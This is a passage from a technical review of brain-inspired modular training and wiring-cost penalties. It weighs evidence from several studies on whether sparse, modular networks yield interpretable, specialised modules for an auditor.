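A squared penalty, a² + c² for a path with weights a and c, does not favor one path over n weaker copies with the same combined effect. If the weights' product is P, the minimum penalty is 2P for one path and n × 2P/n, also 2P, for the copies. Pieper and Petrosyan (2020), in *Nonconvex Penalization for Sparse Neural Networks*, derive a general formula that covers both penalties. They also found that under a penalty equivalent to the squared one, their networks tended to form clusters of nearly identical neurons, each with a very small weight.

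These calculations apply only approximately to BIMT, because Liu and colleagues mostly used SiLU neurons, which follow a smooth curve similar to ReLU. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one leaves the output unchanged for a ReLU neuron but changes it slightly for a SiLU neuron.

L1 discourages duplicate neurons but doesn't always discourage duplicate connections. Soligo and colleagues point out that L1 penalizes two weights of size x as much as one of size 2x. If two copies of a neuron already exist, a later neuron can read from one or both with the same total penalty. Soligo and colleagues therefore penalize each weight by the logarithm of one plus its size, scaled by distance. Ignoring distance, two weights of 1 then have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of 2 has a penalty of 1.10, so using one connection lowers the penalty.

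An L1 penalty favors computing a feature once over duplicating it, but taking distance into account can reverse this. Suppose two inputs lie 0.8 of a layer's width apart, two outputs lie at the same two positions, and their other connections keep all four in place. Both outputs use the same feature, which depends equally on both inputs. The network can compute the feature once, in a neuron that serves both outputs, or twice, in a separate neuron beside each output. If each input has an effect of 1 on each output, the lowest possible penalties are as follows.

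| Arrangement | L1 penalty | Wiring-cost penalty (A = 2, y\* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared neuron | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| Two copies, one beside each output | 5.66 | 1.70 |

The L1 penalty is lower for one shared neuron than for two copies. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) reports that squared penalties also encourage outputs to share neurons. With distance included, the two copies incur less than half the penalty of the shared neuron, because a shared neuron needs long connections on both sides and each copy needs only one long connection, on its input side. An auditor who finds a feature in one module of a BIMT network therefore can't assume it is the only copy, and if there is another, ablating the first would leave it working.

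### One neuron, two jobs

Polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem for an auditor than duplicates, and an L1 penalty does little to prevent them. The neuron from the earlier example stores features A and B with weights of +1 and −1. Its two incoming and two outgoing weights add up to an L1 penalty of 4. Giving each feature its own neuron would also take four weights of size 1, so the penalty would be the same.

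The penalty is therefore the same for both arrangements. Only the prediction loss reflects the errors that sharing causes. If A and B rarely occur together, or if the layer has too few neurons, training may well leave A and B in one neuron.

Penalizing distance helps when the two features belong to different parts of the network. If the connections for A lie at one end of a layer and those for B lie 0.8 of its width away, two separate neurons incur a penalty of 0.4. A shared neuron at A's end incurs 3.6, because both of B's connections have to cross the gap. But if the connections for A and B lie side by side, sharing a neuron adds almost nothing to the penalty. A wiring-cost penalty thus discourages neurons from serving distant functions but not from serving several functions within one module, so the modules may be easy to see while the neurons inside them remain hard to interpret.

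### What the formula leaves unpriced

The penalty is a sum over weights and biases. It has no separate term for anything else that affects a network's computation, whether or not trained networks use it.

The penalty on a connection is the same whether its neuron is active for every input or for one in a million. Rarely used connections are more likely to disappear, because they do less to reduce the average prediction loss, but you can't tell from the penalty on a surviving connection when that connection matters. Other penalties do depend on activity. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) multiply the square of each outgoing weight by the activation of the neuron it comes from. They trained networks to compute four independent functions, each of a different input. Adding noise of constant size to the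 neurons, which has the same effect as a squared penalty on weights, left the four inputs mixed together. Noise that grew with a neuron's activation separated them, as did the penalty derived from that noise.

The penalty also doesn't depend on how much information a connection carries. An activation can take many values, so it can encode several pieces of information at once. For instance, a neuron could receive two digits with weights of 1 and 0.1, so that a 3 and a 7 produce an activation of 3.7. Later neurons would need more connections to separate the digits, and those would add to the penalty. But the connection that carries 3.7 adds the same amount as one of equal weight and length that carries only the 3.

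The other gaps appear in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Most transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale a set of activations by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. If all the weights and biases that feed such a layer shrink by half, its output stays almost the same, so the penalty can fall without changing the computation. Normalization also makes each activation depend on all the others in the set, even though no penalized connection joins them. Liu and colleagues removed these layers from their small transformers because normalization conflicts with their goal of sparsity, and left a better solution for later work.

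Transformers process text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use attention to move information between them. For each token, the network computes a query, which represents the kind of information to look for, and a key, which represents the kind of information the token contains. It compares queries with keys and converts the results into shares that determine how much information each token receives from the others. BIMT penalizes the weights that produce the queries and keys, but not the comparison or the conversion, which contain no trainable weights. The resulting links between tokens, which change with every text, are therefore not penalized. Taking information from a token a thousand places back adds no more to the penalty than taking it from the previous one, because the penalty measures the distance between neurons, not between tokens.

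Transformers also have residual connections, which carry activations past a block of the network and add them to the block's output. The penalty doesn't apply to these connections because they have no trainable weights. But they make swaps harder, because a neuron that moves in one layer must make the same move in every layer they join. Attention usually runs in several parallel units called heads, and a neuron can be swapped only with others in its own head, although two whole heads in the same layer can also be swapped. A peer reviewer of the BIMT paper doubted that placing and swapping neurons would work in larger networks, and Liu and colleagues replied that an explicit hierarchy of modules and submodules might be needed.

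## What the penalty does in small networks

Liu and colleagues first tried BIMT on problems whose structure they knew in advance, so they could check whether a trained network split into modules and whether those modules matched that structure.

### Formulas with known parts

In one problem, the network received four numbers between −1 and 1 and had to compute two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

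Each output depends on only two of the inputs, so the network can compute both outputs without mixing the pairs. After training with BIMT, the network consisted of two modules side by side. One ran from x₂ and x₄ to the first output, and the other from x₁ and x₃ to the second.

Another problem had three outputs, x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One layer kept just three active neurons, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. A further problem required the network to compute the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One layer shrank to a single active neuron, whose activation closely followed the quantity under the square root.

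These networks are small enough to write out as equations. Liu and colleagues worked out that the first network approximates the square of x by

$$-1.33x + 1.84 \times \text{SiLU}(1.53x)$$

At x = 1 this gives 0.98, which is nearly right, but at x = −1 it gives only 0.83. An auditor could find that error by arithmetic, without running the network. Another network, which sorted points into two crescent shapes, ended up with six useful hidden neurons. The team deleted that network's visible weights one at a time and found that it needed every one to classify the points correctly.

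The team also compared BIMT with its components on one further formula. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without clear modules. Adding either the length penalty or swaps made the diagram easier to read, and adding both produced two clean parallel modules. The team then set more and more of the smallest weights to zero and measured how much the error rose. L1 with the length penalty did as well as full BIMT, and both did better than L1 alone. In this test, the length penalty reduced the number of weights the network needed, while swaps mainly made the diagram easier to read.

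### Nine neurons and a tempting explanation

There are 24 ways to rearrange four objects. In the permutation task, the network received two of these rearrangements and had to output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. It represented each rearrangement by an embedding, a list of numbers that training can adjust. After BIMT, the network used only nine of those numbers.

Each rearrangement can also be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, a square table of nine numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The obvious explanation for the nine neurons is that the network had learned these matrices. Liu and colleagues say the count agrees exactly with this theory, and they found that one of the nine neurons marks whether a rearrangement is even or odd.

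They then tested the explanation by searching for a linear transformation that would turn the matrices into the network's nine numbers. The best one left a squared error of 56%, and searches from 100 different starting points gave the same result. So the nine neurons are not just the matrix entries in another form. The team suspect that the network combines several representations in a way that needs fewer large numbers than any one of them. An auditor who relied only on the matching count of nine would have had a neat but probably unfaithful explanation, even though the network is tiny and mathematicians completely understand its task.

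### Three modules that need each other

In the modular addition task, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 make 11. With BIMT, the network formed a tree structure with three roots, each the base of a separate module. Two of the modules arranged the numbers in a circle and the third in a bow tie. The complete network answered every question correctly. When Liu and colleagues removed one module, accuracy fell to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module.

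The paper's comparison to majority voting is a little misleading. With three reliable voters, any two would be enough, but here, when one module is removed, the remaining two are usually wrong. It seems more likely that each module scores all 59 answers and that only the total score reliably picks out the right one.

For example, suppose a module places the answers around a circle and scores each by the cosine of its angle from the correct answer. The correct answer scores 1 and the answers on either side of it score 0.994, so a small error could give one of them the highest score. A second module may arrange the answers in a different order. Two answers that nearly tie in the first module can then have very different scores in the second, and adding the two modules' scores widens the gap between them.

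This limits what an auditor can learn from one module. Its circle shows how it represents numbers, but the network's answer also depends on the other two modules. Ablation results are also harder to interpret. The three removals caused drops of 85, 71 and 66 percentage points, which add up to 222, so they can't be each module's share of the network's performance. The auditor has to study the modules in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from three pairs with three modules to 190 pairs with 20.

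Something similar happened in a small transformer that Liu and colleagues trained with BIMT. Given one example of a number multiplied by an unknown factor, it had to multiply a new number by the same factor. The diagram clearly showed which neurons were active, but no single neuron determined the factor. Pairs of neurons carried information about it nonlinearly.

### A change of one part in a million

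Liu and colleagues also retrained the modular addition network after adding random noise to its starting weights. The smallest noise had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. The modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output looked quite different. The team suspect that training passes many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to a different solution.

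Entirely new starting weights changed the network more, but some features recurred. The number of modules was usually odd, and the same pattern of three neurons feeding one appeared many times.

A circuit diagram therefore describes only one set of trained weights. If a developer retrains the network on the same data with the same settings, the auditor's old diagram may no longer apply. Even rounding could cause such a change, since processors that add numbers in a different order get slightly different sums. The auditor would still know from the recurring features what to look for, but not which neurons to examine. Liu's team didn't repeat the test without the penalty, so the results don't show that BIMT causes the instability.

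Two networks trained by the same method can differ, so a fair comparison of training methods needs several networks trained by each.

### Does length add anything to sparsity?

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits. One had no penalty, one had L1 alone, one had L1 with length, one had L1 with swaps, and one had all three, which is BIMT.

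Nainani then had a program search each network for a circuit that detects circles. The program used pairs of similar digits, such as an 8, which contains circles, and a 3, which doesn't. It ran the network on the 3 but replaced one neuron's activation with the value from the 8 (activation patching). If the output moved towards the output for the 8, that neuron probably helped to tell the digits apart. The neurons with the largest effects made up the circuit. A second search, for a circuit that detects straight lines, used pairs such as 4 and 9.

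The main measure of quality is the logit difference, which is the gap between the circuit's logits and the whole network's. Logits are the scores the network computes for the ten digits before outputting one. A lower difference means the circuit reproduces the network's output more closely. Circuit sparsity runs from 0 to 1, and a higher figure means a smaller circuit.

| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, straight lines | Circuit sparsity, circles |
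|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.955 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.963 |
| L1 with length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.982 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.986 |

Nainani concludes that BIMT "significantly improves the efficiency and quality" of automated circuit discovery. That is true compared with the network trained without a penalty, but plain L1 achieves most of the same improvement, closing 86% of the gap between no penalty and BIMT for circles and 99% for straight lines.

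BIMT scores clearly better than L1 for circles, where the 95% intervals don't overlap. For straight lines the two are practically equal, and L1 with length scores slightly worse than L1 alone. The gain for circles looks smaller when measured by accuracy, since BIMT's circuit told 3s from 8s correctly 97.0% of the time and the L1 circuit 96.1%.

The evidence on efficiency is weaker. The search took 93.8 seconds for circles with BIMT, 94.3 with L1 and 95.4 with no penalty. For straight lines, it took 84.5, 86.1 and 86.5 seconds. These savings range from 0.6% to 2.3%. Nainani attributes them to a smaller search space, but a much smaller search space should have saved far more time.

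The intervals also leave out an important source of uncertainty, which is how much the results would vary if each network were trained again. Nainani calculated them by testing the same five networks on 50 samples of 500 images, so they only show how much the results vary with the images. Given the experiment with noise of one millionth, one network per method seems like weak evidence. The logit difference also has no fixed scale. If all of a network's scores were half as large, the difference would halve too, even if the circuit were equally good.

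Circuit sparsity provides the most consistent evidence that length matters. BIMT's circuits were sparser than L1's in both tasks, and those from L1 with length but no swaps were nearly as sparse as BIMT's. This agrees with the test in which Liu's team deleted small weights. But Nainani warns that a network penalized this heavily may pack unrelated features into its few remaining neurons, which would make the smaller circuit no easier to understand.

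### Recurrent networks with a layout

In a recurrent network, each neuron's activation feeds back into the network at the next moment, so the network can remember earlier inputs. Any neuron can connect to any other, so the network is laid out more like a brain than a stack of layers. In 2023, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues added a wiring-cost penalty to such networks and reported that these "spatially embedded" networks became modular and that nearby neurons developed related activity. They also found that single neurons responded to several aspects of the task at once. Neuroscientists see this mixed selectivity in real brains too, but for an auditor it resembles the problem of polysemantic units.

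Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, studied these networks further. They placed 100 neurons in a three-dimensional box and trained them to remember a location on a grid, then choose which of two options was closer to it. The penalty on each weight was

$$|\text{weight}| \times \text{distance} \times \text{communicability}$$

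Communicability measures how easily signals can pass between two neurons by all possible routes, including indirect ones. The baseline was plain L1.

Both kinds of network became more modular during training, the spatial ones more so than the L1 ones. They also differed in the entropy of their weights, which is high when the weights are spread evenly over the connections and low when a few connections hold most of the total. Among spatial networks, the more modular ones had lower entropy, but modular L1 networks still had high entropy. Networks with the same modularity score can therefore be wired quite differently.

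Since the full penalty multiplies distance by a second term, Sheeran and colleagues also trained networks with the distance term alone, and these had the lowest entropy. So penalizing length changes the wiring in a way that L1 does not. It makes the strong connections easier to locate, because they are mostly short.

The effect of distance can also weaken as training continues. In one example from the study, the correlation between a connection's length and its strength weakened from −0.43 halfway through training to −0.28 at the end. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes a similar sequence in other spatial networks, which developed their geometry first and then partly lost it as they learned the task.

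In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) used BIMT on a recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons arranged in a 20 × 20 square. The network learned 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. Many of these tasks share steps, so a group of neurons could specialise in one step and be used for several tasks.

The team grouped the neurons by how much each one's activity varied during each task. To measure how closely each group clustered, they counted isolated neurons, meaning those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours, and calculated how far each group spread. They compared the results with 10,000 random rearrangements of the same neurons. The BIMT network was far more clustered than the random versions, while networks trained with L1 or no penalty looked no different from them.

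This shows that groups of neurons with similar activity and spatial groups can emerge together. It is less informative as a comparison with L1, since sorting an L1 network's neurons after training could produce similar patches. A stronger test would measure whether connections between groups are weaker under BIMT than under L1, which neither measure does.

*Growing Brains* does compare how much error the networks make with a given number of active neurons, which sorting can't affect. BIMT did better than L1 on the square grid, but the two methods did about equally well when the neurons were placed in a line, and also on a harder set of 84 tasks. Penalizing length therefore gave the networks a spatial order each time, but made them sparser for the same error only in the square layout. Like the brain, the BIMT network had short wiring on average but kept some long connections. Some fairly strong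 ones spanned more than half the width of the square, probably between modules.

### Larger models with a map

That network of 400 neurons, with about 188,000 weights, is the largest described here with a penalty on connection length. The only transformer among the penalized networks is the one from Liu's team, which has two layers and represents each item with 32 numbers. No published language model of a useful size appears to have a true wiring-cost penalty, so premise 2 remains untested at that scale.

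The nearest substitutes are topographic models, in which neighbouring units do similar things, as in the brain's maps of the visual field. The largest topographic language models have about 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) trained several of them in *TopoNets*. They arranged the units of one layer in each block on a sheet and rewarded the model when the pattern of weights on the sheet resembled a blurred copy of itself, which favours units with weights similar to their neighbours'. This reward does not penalise long connections, so any effect on modularity would not be direct evidence about wiring costs.

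Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, compared activations instead of weights. For each layer, their penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{corr}(r, d)\right)$$

Here r lists the correlation between each pair of units' activations, and d lists how close the two units are. The penalty is lowest when the nearest units have the most strongly correlated activations. Rathi and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for wiring length that takes little compute.

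They then looked for patches of units that respond more to verbs or more to nouns. On a scale where 1 means perfect clustering and 0 means none, their model scored 0.48 and an otherwise identical model without the penalty scored 0.11. The patches were much clearer for concrete words than for abstract ones (0.80 against 0.23). An auditor looking for something like deception would probably need abstract features, where the patches are less clear.

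Clustering can also appear without the expected meaning. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model that limits some connections to nearby units, which is closer to a wiring constraint. Rathi and colleagues tested an earlier version, which scored 0.66 for verb and noun clustering, higher than their own model. Yet only about 11% of its units reliably distinguished verbs from nouns. This shows that a smooth map may contain little information about the distinction an auditor cares about, though it doesn't show which method is better, because the two models also differ in training data and design.

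Evidence from image models points to a similar limit inside the patches. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained transformers to recognise 100 kinds of image, with a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring units. For each of 20 kinds, they picked the 16 units that responded most and copied their activations into the network while it processed a different image. Without the penalty, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random units. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79.

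The chosen units had therefore become more influential as a group. But they lay only 6% closer together than before, so "cluster" overstates how tightly they were grouped. The average selectivity of single neurons for one kind of image barely changed, going from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty reorganises groups of neurons without making individual neurons any easier to read.

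Much larger models can also have modules, but through other methods. *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) applies one such method to models of up to 32 billion parameters. The method gives the units no positions and does not penalise distance. Instead, it sorts groups of weights by which kinds of training data would change them most, and assigns each group to a shared module or a specialised one. The designers label the kinds of data in advance and create one specialised module for each label. An ability that nobody has labelled gets no module of its own, which is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for unknown abilities.

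## Whether separate modules do separate jobs

Once a network has split into modules, an auditor will want to label them. Premise 3, that structurally separate modules do separate jobs, would justify the labels.

### How cleanly a network splits

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measure separation with a graph cut. They ignore the signs of the weights and divide the nodes into groups. For each group, they add up the weights that lead out of it and divide by the group's volume, which is the total weight attached to its nodes. The normalized cut is the sum of these fractions:

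$$\text{normalized cut} = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{\text{weight leaving the group}}{\text{volume of the group}}$$

For example, a network might have two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, C and D. The connections A–C and B–D have weights of 0.9, while A–D and B–C have weights of 0.1. The weights of each node's connections add up to 1, so grouping A with C and B with D gives each group a volume of 2. Connections with a total weight of 0.2 leave each group. That is 0.1 of the group's volume, and adding the two groups' fractions gives a cut of 0.2. Grouping A with D and B with C gives a cut of 1.8, and the higher cut means a less clean split.

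Dividing the cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's weight that leads outside the group, which is 10% for the better grouping. Large networks have too many possible groupings to try, so Filan's team use spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that searches for a grouping with a low cut.

A low cut can arise by chance, because any network with a few strong weights and many weak ones will split somewhere, and one with many zeros will split more easily. The team therefore randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled copies, and compare their cuts with the original's. Each copy has the same weights as the original, so a consistent difference must come from how training arranged them.

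The four weights in the example can be shuffled into six different arrangements. Two of them allow a cut of 0.2. In the other four, the strong weights meet at one node and the best cut is 1.05. The original network's cut of 0.2 is lower than the average of 0.77, but a third of the arrangements match it, so its clean split is no evidence that training produced any structure. In a network with thousands of weights, random shuffling rarely produces such a clean split.

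The baseline matters for wiring-cost penalties because plain L1 can fail this test. In unpruned, fully connected image classifiers, L1 lowered the cut but made the networks compare less well with their shuffled copies. Someone who looked only at the cut would have concluded that L1 had organised the network.

A network can also split more cleanly than its shuffled copies without being very modular. The team trained ten networks on handwritten digits, deleted 90% of the weights and divided each network into ten groups. All ten networks split more cleanly than any of their 320 copies. But the average cut was 7.14, against 7.40 for the copies, so 71% of a typical group's weight led outside it, compared with 74% in the copies. An earlier paper on this method, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

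Some evidence suggests that the split follows the task. Filan and colleagues trained networks on two images placed side by side. In one version, the network had to add the class numbers of the two images, so it could usefully process each half separately. In the other, both images belonged to the same class. Networks trained on the addition version beat their shuffled copies by a wider margin than networks trained on the same-class version, although their cuts were no lower.

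### What a group of neurons does

Functional specialization is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as a job. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used two proxies in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. A group of neurons is important if removing it harms the network's performance, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same input features. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

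In ordinary image classifiers that nobody had trained to be modular, groups of neurons found by spectral clustering were important more often than chance would predict, though not always more important on average. The groups were also reliably more coherent than random ones, but only for features other than the class label. So the neurons in a group tended to have something in common, but it wasn't the kind of object in the image, which an auditor would probably try first.

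Some of these groupings were based only on the weights, without running the network on any data. That supports a weak version of premise 3, in which wiring gives some information about function, but it doesn't show that each group has a job of its own.

Researchers can also define modules by function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) applies a modularity score to the similarities between units instead of the connections between them. Modules found this way may not match the wiring.

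### Two modules with adjustable wiring

The most direct test of premise 3 comes from Béna and Goodman (2025). In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, they connected two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each and varied how separate the modules were. Each module received a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise.

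This task divides neatly because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even. Structural separation should therefore lead to specialization on this task if it does on any.

The 25 neurons in one module have 625 possible connections to the other module. Béna and Goodman allowed a fraction p of these in each direction and left each module fully connected inside. For this layout, the standard modularity score is

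$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

The score runs from 0, when every connection is present, to 0.5, when there are none.

| Connections in each direction | p | Modularity score Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| about 62 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| about 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

The researchers measured specialization in three ways. In probing, they trained a separate small network to read each digit from one module's activations. In ablation, they trained a network to read the digits from both modules, then switched one module off and measured how much worse the network read each digit. Third, they checked whether a module's activations stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

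Suppose a probe reads a module's own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time. Rescaling these accuracies so that chance (10%) is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1 gives 0.94 and 0.50. The specialization score is the difference, 0.44. A fully specialized module would score 1, because the probe would read the module's own digit perfectly and the other digit only at chance.

All three measures gave a similar result. Specialization was weak even at scores above 0.4, which Béna and Goodman describe as very modular, and rose sharply only near the maximum. This is probably because a score of 0.41 still leaves about 62 connections in each direction (see table), far more than the task needs, so each module can receive detailed information about the other's digit. Almost all the connection counts that matter for specialization have scores between 0.41 and 0.5, so the score hardly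 changes across them.

Modules also specialized more when each had its own input than when both saw both digits. With shared inputs, specialization depended mainly on the number of neurons, appearing when a module was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Specialization largely disappeared when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other.

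The link between scarcity and specialization is encouraging for wiring-cost penalties, because they limit connections and, in practice, active neurons. But a network that still had plenty of capacity under the penalty would face less pressure to specialize.

Specialization also changed while the network was running. In densely connected networks, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. If one digit appeared before the other, both modules started to specialize in the visible digit, even the module that would later receive the other one. A label that fits a module at one moment may therefore be wrong a few steps later.

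These networks are tiny, and Béna and Goodman imposed the separation instead of letting a penalty produce it. They also acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure. But small networks can still provide a counterexample, and these show that a high modularity score doesn't guarantee specialization, even on a task chosen to encourage it.

### Training for clean clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to separate. They divided the neurons on each side of a layer into four equal groups before training, then rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them. Their measure of clusterability is

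$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights inside groups}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}$$

No distance is involved, so this tests modularity rather than wiring costs. Squaring the weights also means that weak links between groups barely lower C. In the four-node example, 10% of the weight crosses between the groups, but C is 0.99. One crossing weight of 1 adds as much to the total as a hundred weights of 0.1, so a network could score well and still pass information between groups through many weak links.

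In an image classifier trained on ten kinds of small picture, ablation showed that one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks.

The control network, trained without the reward, also had groups of neurons that specialized in particular classes. The reward had separated the groups without making them more specialized. An auditor who examined only the modular network could easily have attributed the specialization to its structure, even though ordinary training also produces it.

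The results for language models were no better. In a version of Google's Gemma trained on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialized by topic, with or without the reward. The modular version of GPT-2 had more examples that only one or two of the four groups could solve alone, whereas in the ordinary version three or four groups could often each solve the same example. The modular groups may have specialized, or each may have become weaker. In another test of the modular GPT-2, no single group could solve 80% of the examples.

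Circuits were smaller in the modular network. To find each circuit, Golechha and colleagues removed connections from the image classifier one after another, keeping only those that helped it recognise a given class. The ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average. The reward acted directly on only 1,024 connections between groups, out of 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections could not explain the difference, and training must have reorganised the rest of the network.

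Circuits can be smaller even when the groups are not specialized. A truck circuit can be small and still take a few neurons from each of the four groups, because the groups' boundaries need not follow the boundaries between classes. The team suggest that they may have looked for specialization at the wrong level of detail, and that the real subtasks might be smaller or larger than a class. That is possible, but an auditor would have the same problem, because the modules don't come with a list of subtasks to test.

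### Tidier weights, unchanged circuits

In Zhang's pruned image classifiers, the weights split more cleanly but the circuits did not shrink. Zhang measured the split by the modularity gap, which is based on a version of the graph cut. The gap is the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the cut of the original, so a higher gap means a cleaner split relative to chance. The table gives the results for the main pruning method, with retraining on labelled images.

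| | Original | 70% of weights deleted | 90% of weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, % of all nodes | 15.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Circuit weights, % of surviving weights | 22.8 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Nodes found in nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

The circuits for different classes did not become more separate either. The pruned circuits used at least as large a share of the network's remaining weights, but they contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights because the whole network had fewer. Counting weights instead of nodes would therefore have made them look much simpler.

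The rise in the gap is also smaller against a stricter baseline. The ordinary shuffle moves the zeros along with the other weights. When Zhang left the zeros in place and shuffled only the remaining weights, the gap at 70% deletion was 0.33 instead of 0.54. Most of the added structure therefore lay in which weights the pruning had removed.

A circuit can be smaller simply because it is a worse copy of the network, so Zhang compared circuits at matched fidelity. For each class, Zhang measured how closely each model's circuit reproduced that model's own decisions, took the lowest of these values as the target, and trimmed every circuit to the smallest size that still reached it. For the American alligator class, this reduced the original model's circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

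Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. If a model labels 10 of 100 images as alligators, a circuit that never gives that answer agrees with the model 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Zhang also closed a loophole in which the network's normalization layers amplify the few nodes left in a circuit.

Retraining could also have confounded the result, since it changes a model even without pruning. Zhang retrained an unpruned copy in the same way, and its circuits grew by 0.24 percentage points. The circuits of the model with 70% of its weights deleted grew by 0.58 points more than that. Retraining therefore did not hide a simplification caused by pruning.

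The small increase may be partly an artefact, because pruned models are more fragile and a fragile model may need a larger circuit to stay accurate under ablation. Fixing a random 10% of nodes at their average activations left the original with 76% of its accuracy, but the retrained model with 70% deleted kept only about half. When Zhang gave the ablated nodes activations from other images instead, the circuits at 90% deletion were no longer clearly larger than the original's. But none of the alternative tests showed a clear decrease in circuit size.

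The size of the extracted circuits matters only if the circuits are meaningful, which Zhang tested by restoring deleted weights. Zhang deleted 70% of the original model's weights without retraining, which damages some classes more than others, and then restored only the deleted weights inside one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, summed over the classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. For the alligator class, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% once its circuit's weights were restored.

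So the circuits contain much of what their classes depend on, at least in the original model, the only one whose circuits Zhang tested this way. This makes the lack of simplification more convincing.

Zhang's result is weaker evidence against a wiring-cost penalty than against pruning. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity or modularity, while pruning removes weights after training has organised the computation. The smaller circuits in Golechha's modular networks and Gao's sparse language models fit this explanation. Zhang has not tested it by training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start.

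### Modules that steer an agent

The best case for premise 3 comes from a method built on BIMT. Soligo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train small networks in three grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. Another added a third dimension. In the last, the agent had to go to the correct key out of two. The networks received the coordinates of nearby objects and had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

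After training with the distance penalty and neuron swaps, the team deleted the weakest weights and neurons and retrained the networks without the penalty. The networks split into modules, each connecting the coordinates along one axis to the moves along that axis. In the obstacle worlds, the modules became completely separate under a strong penalty. In the key world, both modules still used the input that identified the correct key, because the agent can't choose a direction without it.

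To find modules automatically, the team started with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to raise a modularity score. It tended to split modules between layers, so the team merged neighbouring modules whenever this raised the sum of two other scores, isolation and correlation alignment. Isolation is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it, and correlation alignment is how well the grouping by weights matches a grouping by activations. Because the method selects for this match, a high alignment score isn't independent evidence that structure follows function.

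The interventions are better evidence. The team disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50 and watched the agent over 10,000 episodes. In the three-dimensional world, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key world, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95%. In the obstacle worlds, agents with a disabled module reached the goal less often, but the share of their moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still seemed to make sensible decisions.

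When the signs of a module's parameters were reversed, the agent still moved along the axis, but in the wrong direction. In the key world, up and down moves led to 37 successes for every failure with the module intact and 9 with it disabled. With its signs reversed, there were 103 failures for every success. An auditor who had labelled this module "vertical navigation" could have predicted both results.

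Modules specialized less when the wiring penalty was weaker. In a less heavily penalized network for the key world, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that specialization depends sharply on how separate the modules are.

At the penalty level where modules emerged, the average return, which here equals the success rate, fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds and by 0.8% in the key world. The networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters.

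The same method revealed a flaw in an agent that played the video game Pong. The agent's network formed only one module, but the remaining connections showed that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. The opponent followed the ball, so an agent trained this way might fail against an opponent that played differently. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the agent with little loss of performance. Other researchers had already reported the flaw, and the example shows the value of a sparse network more than of separate modules.

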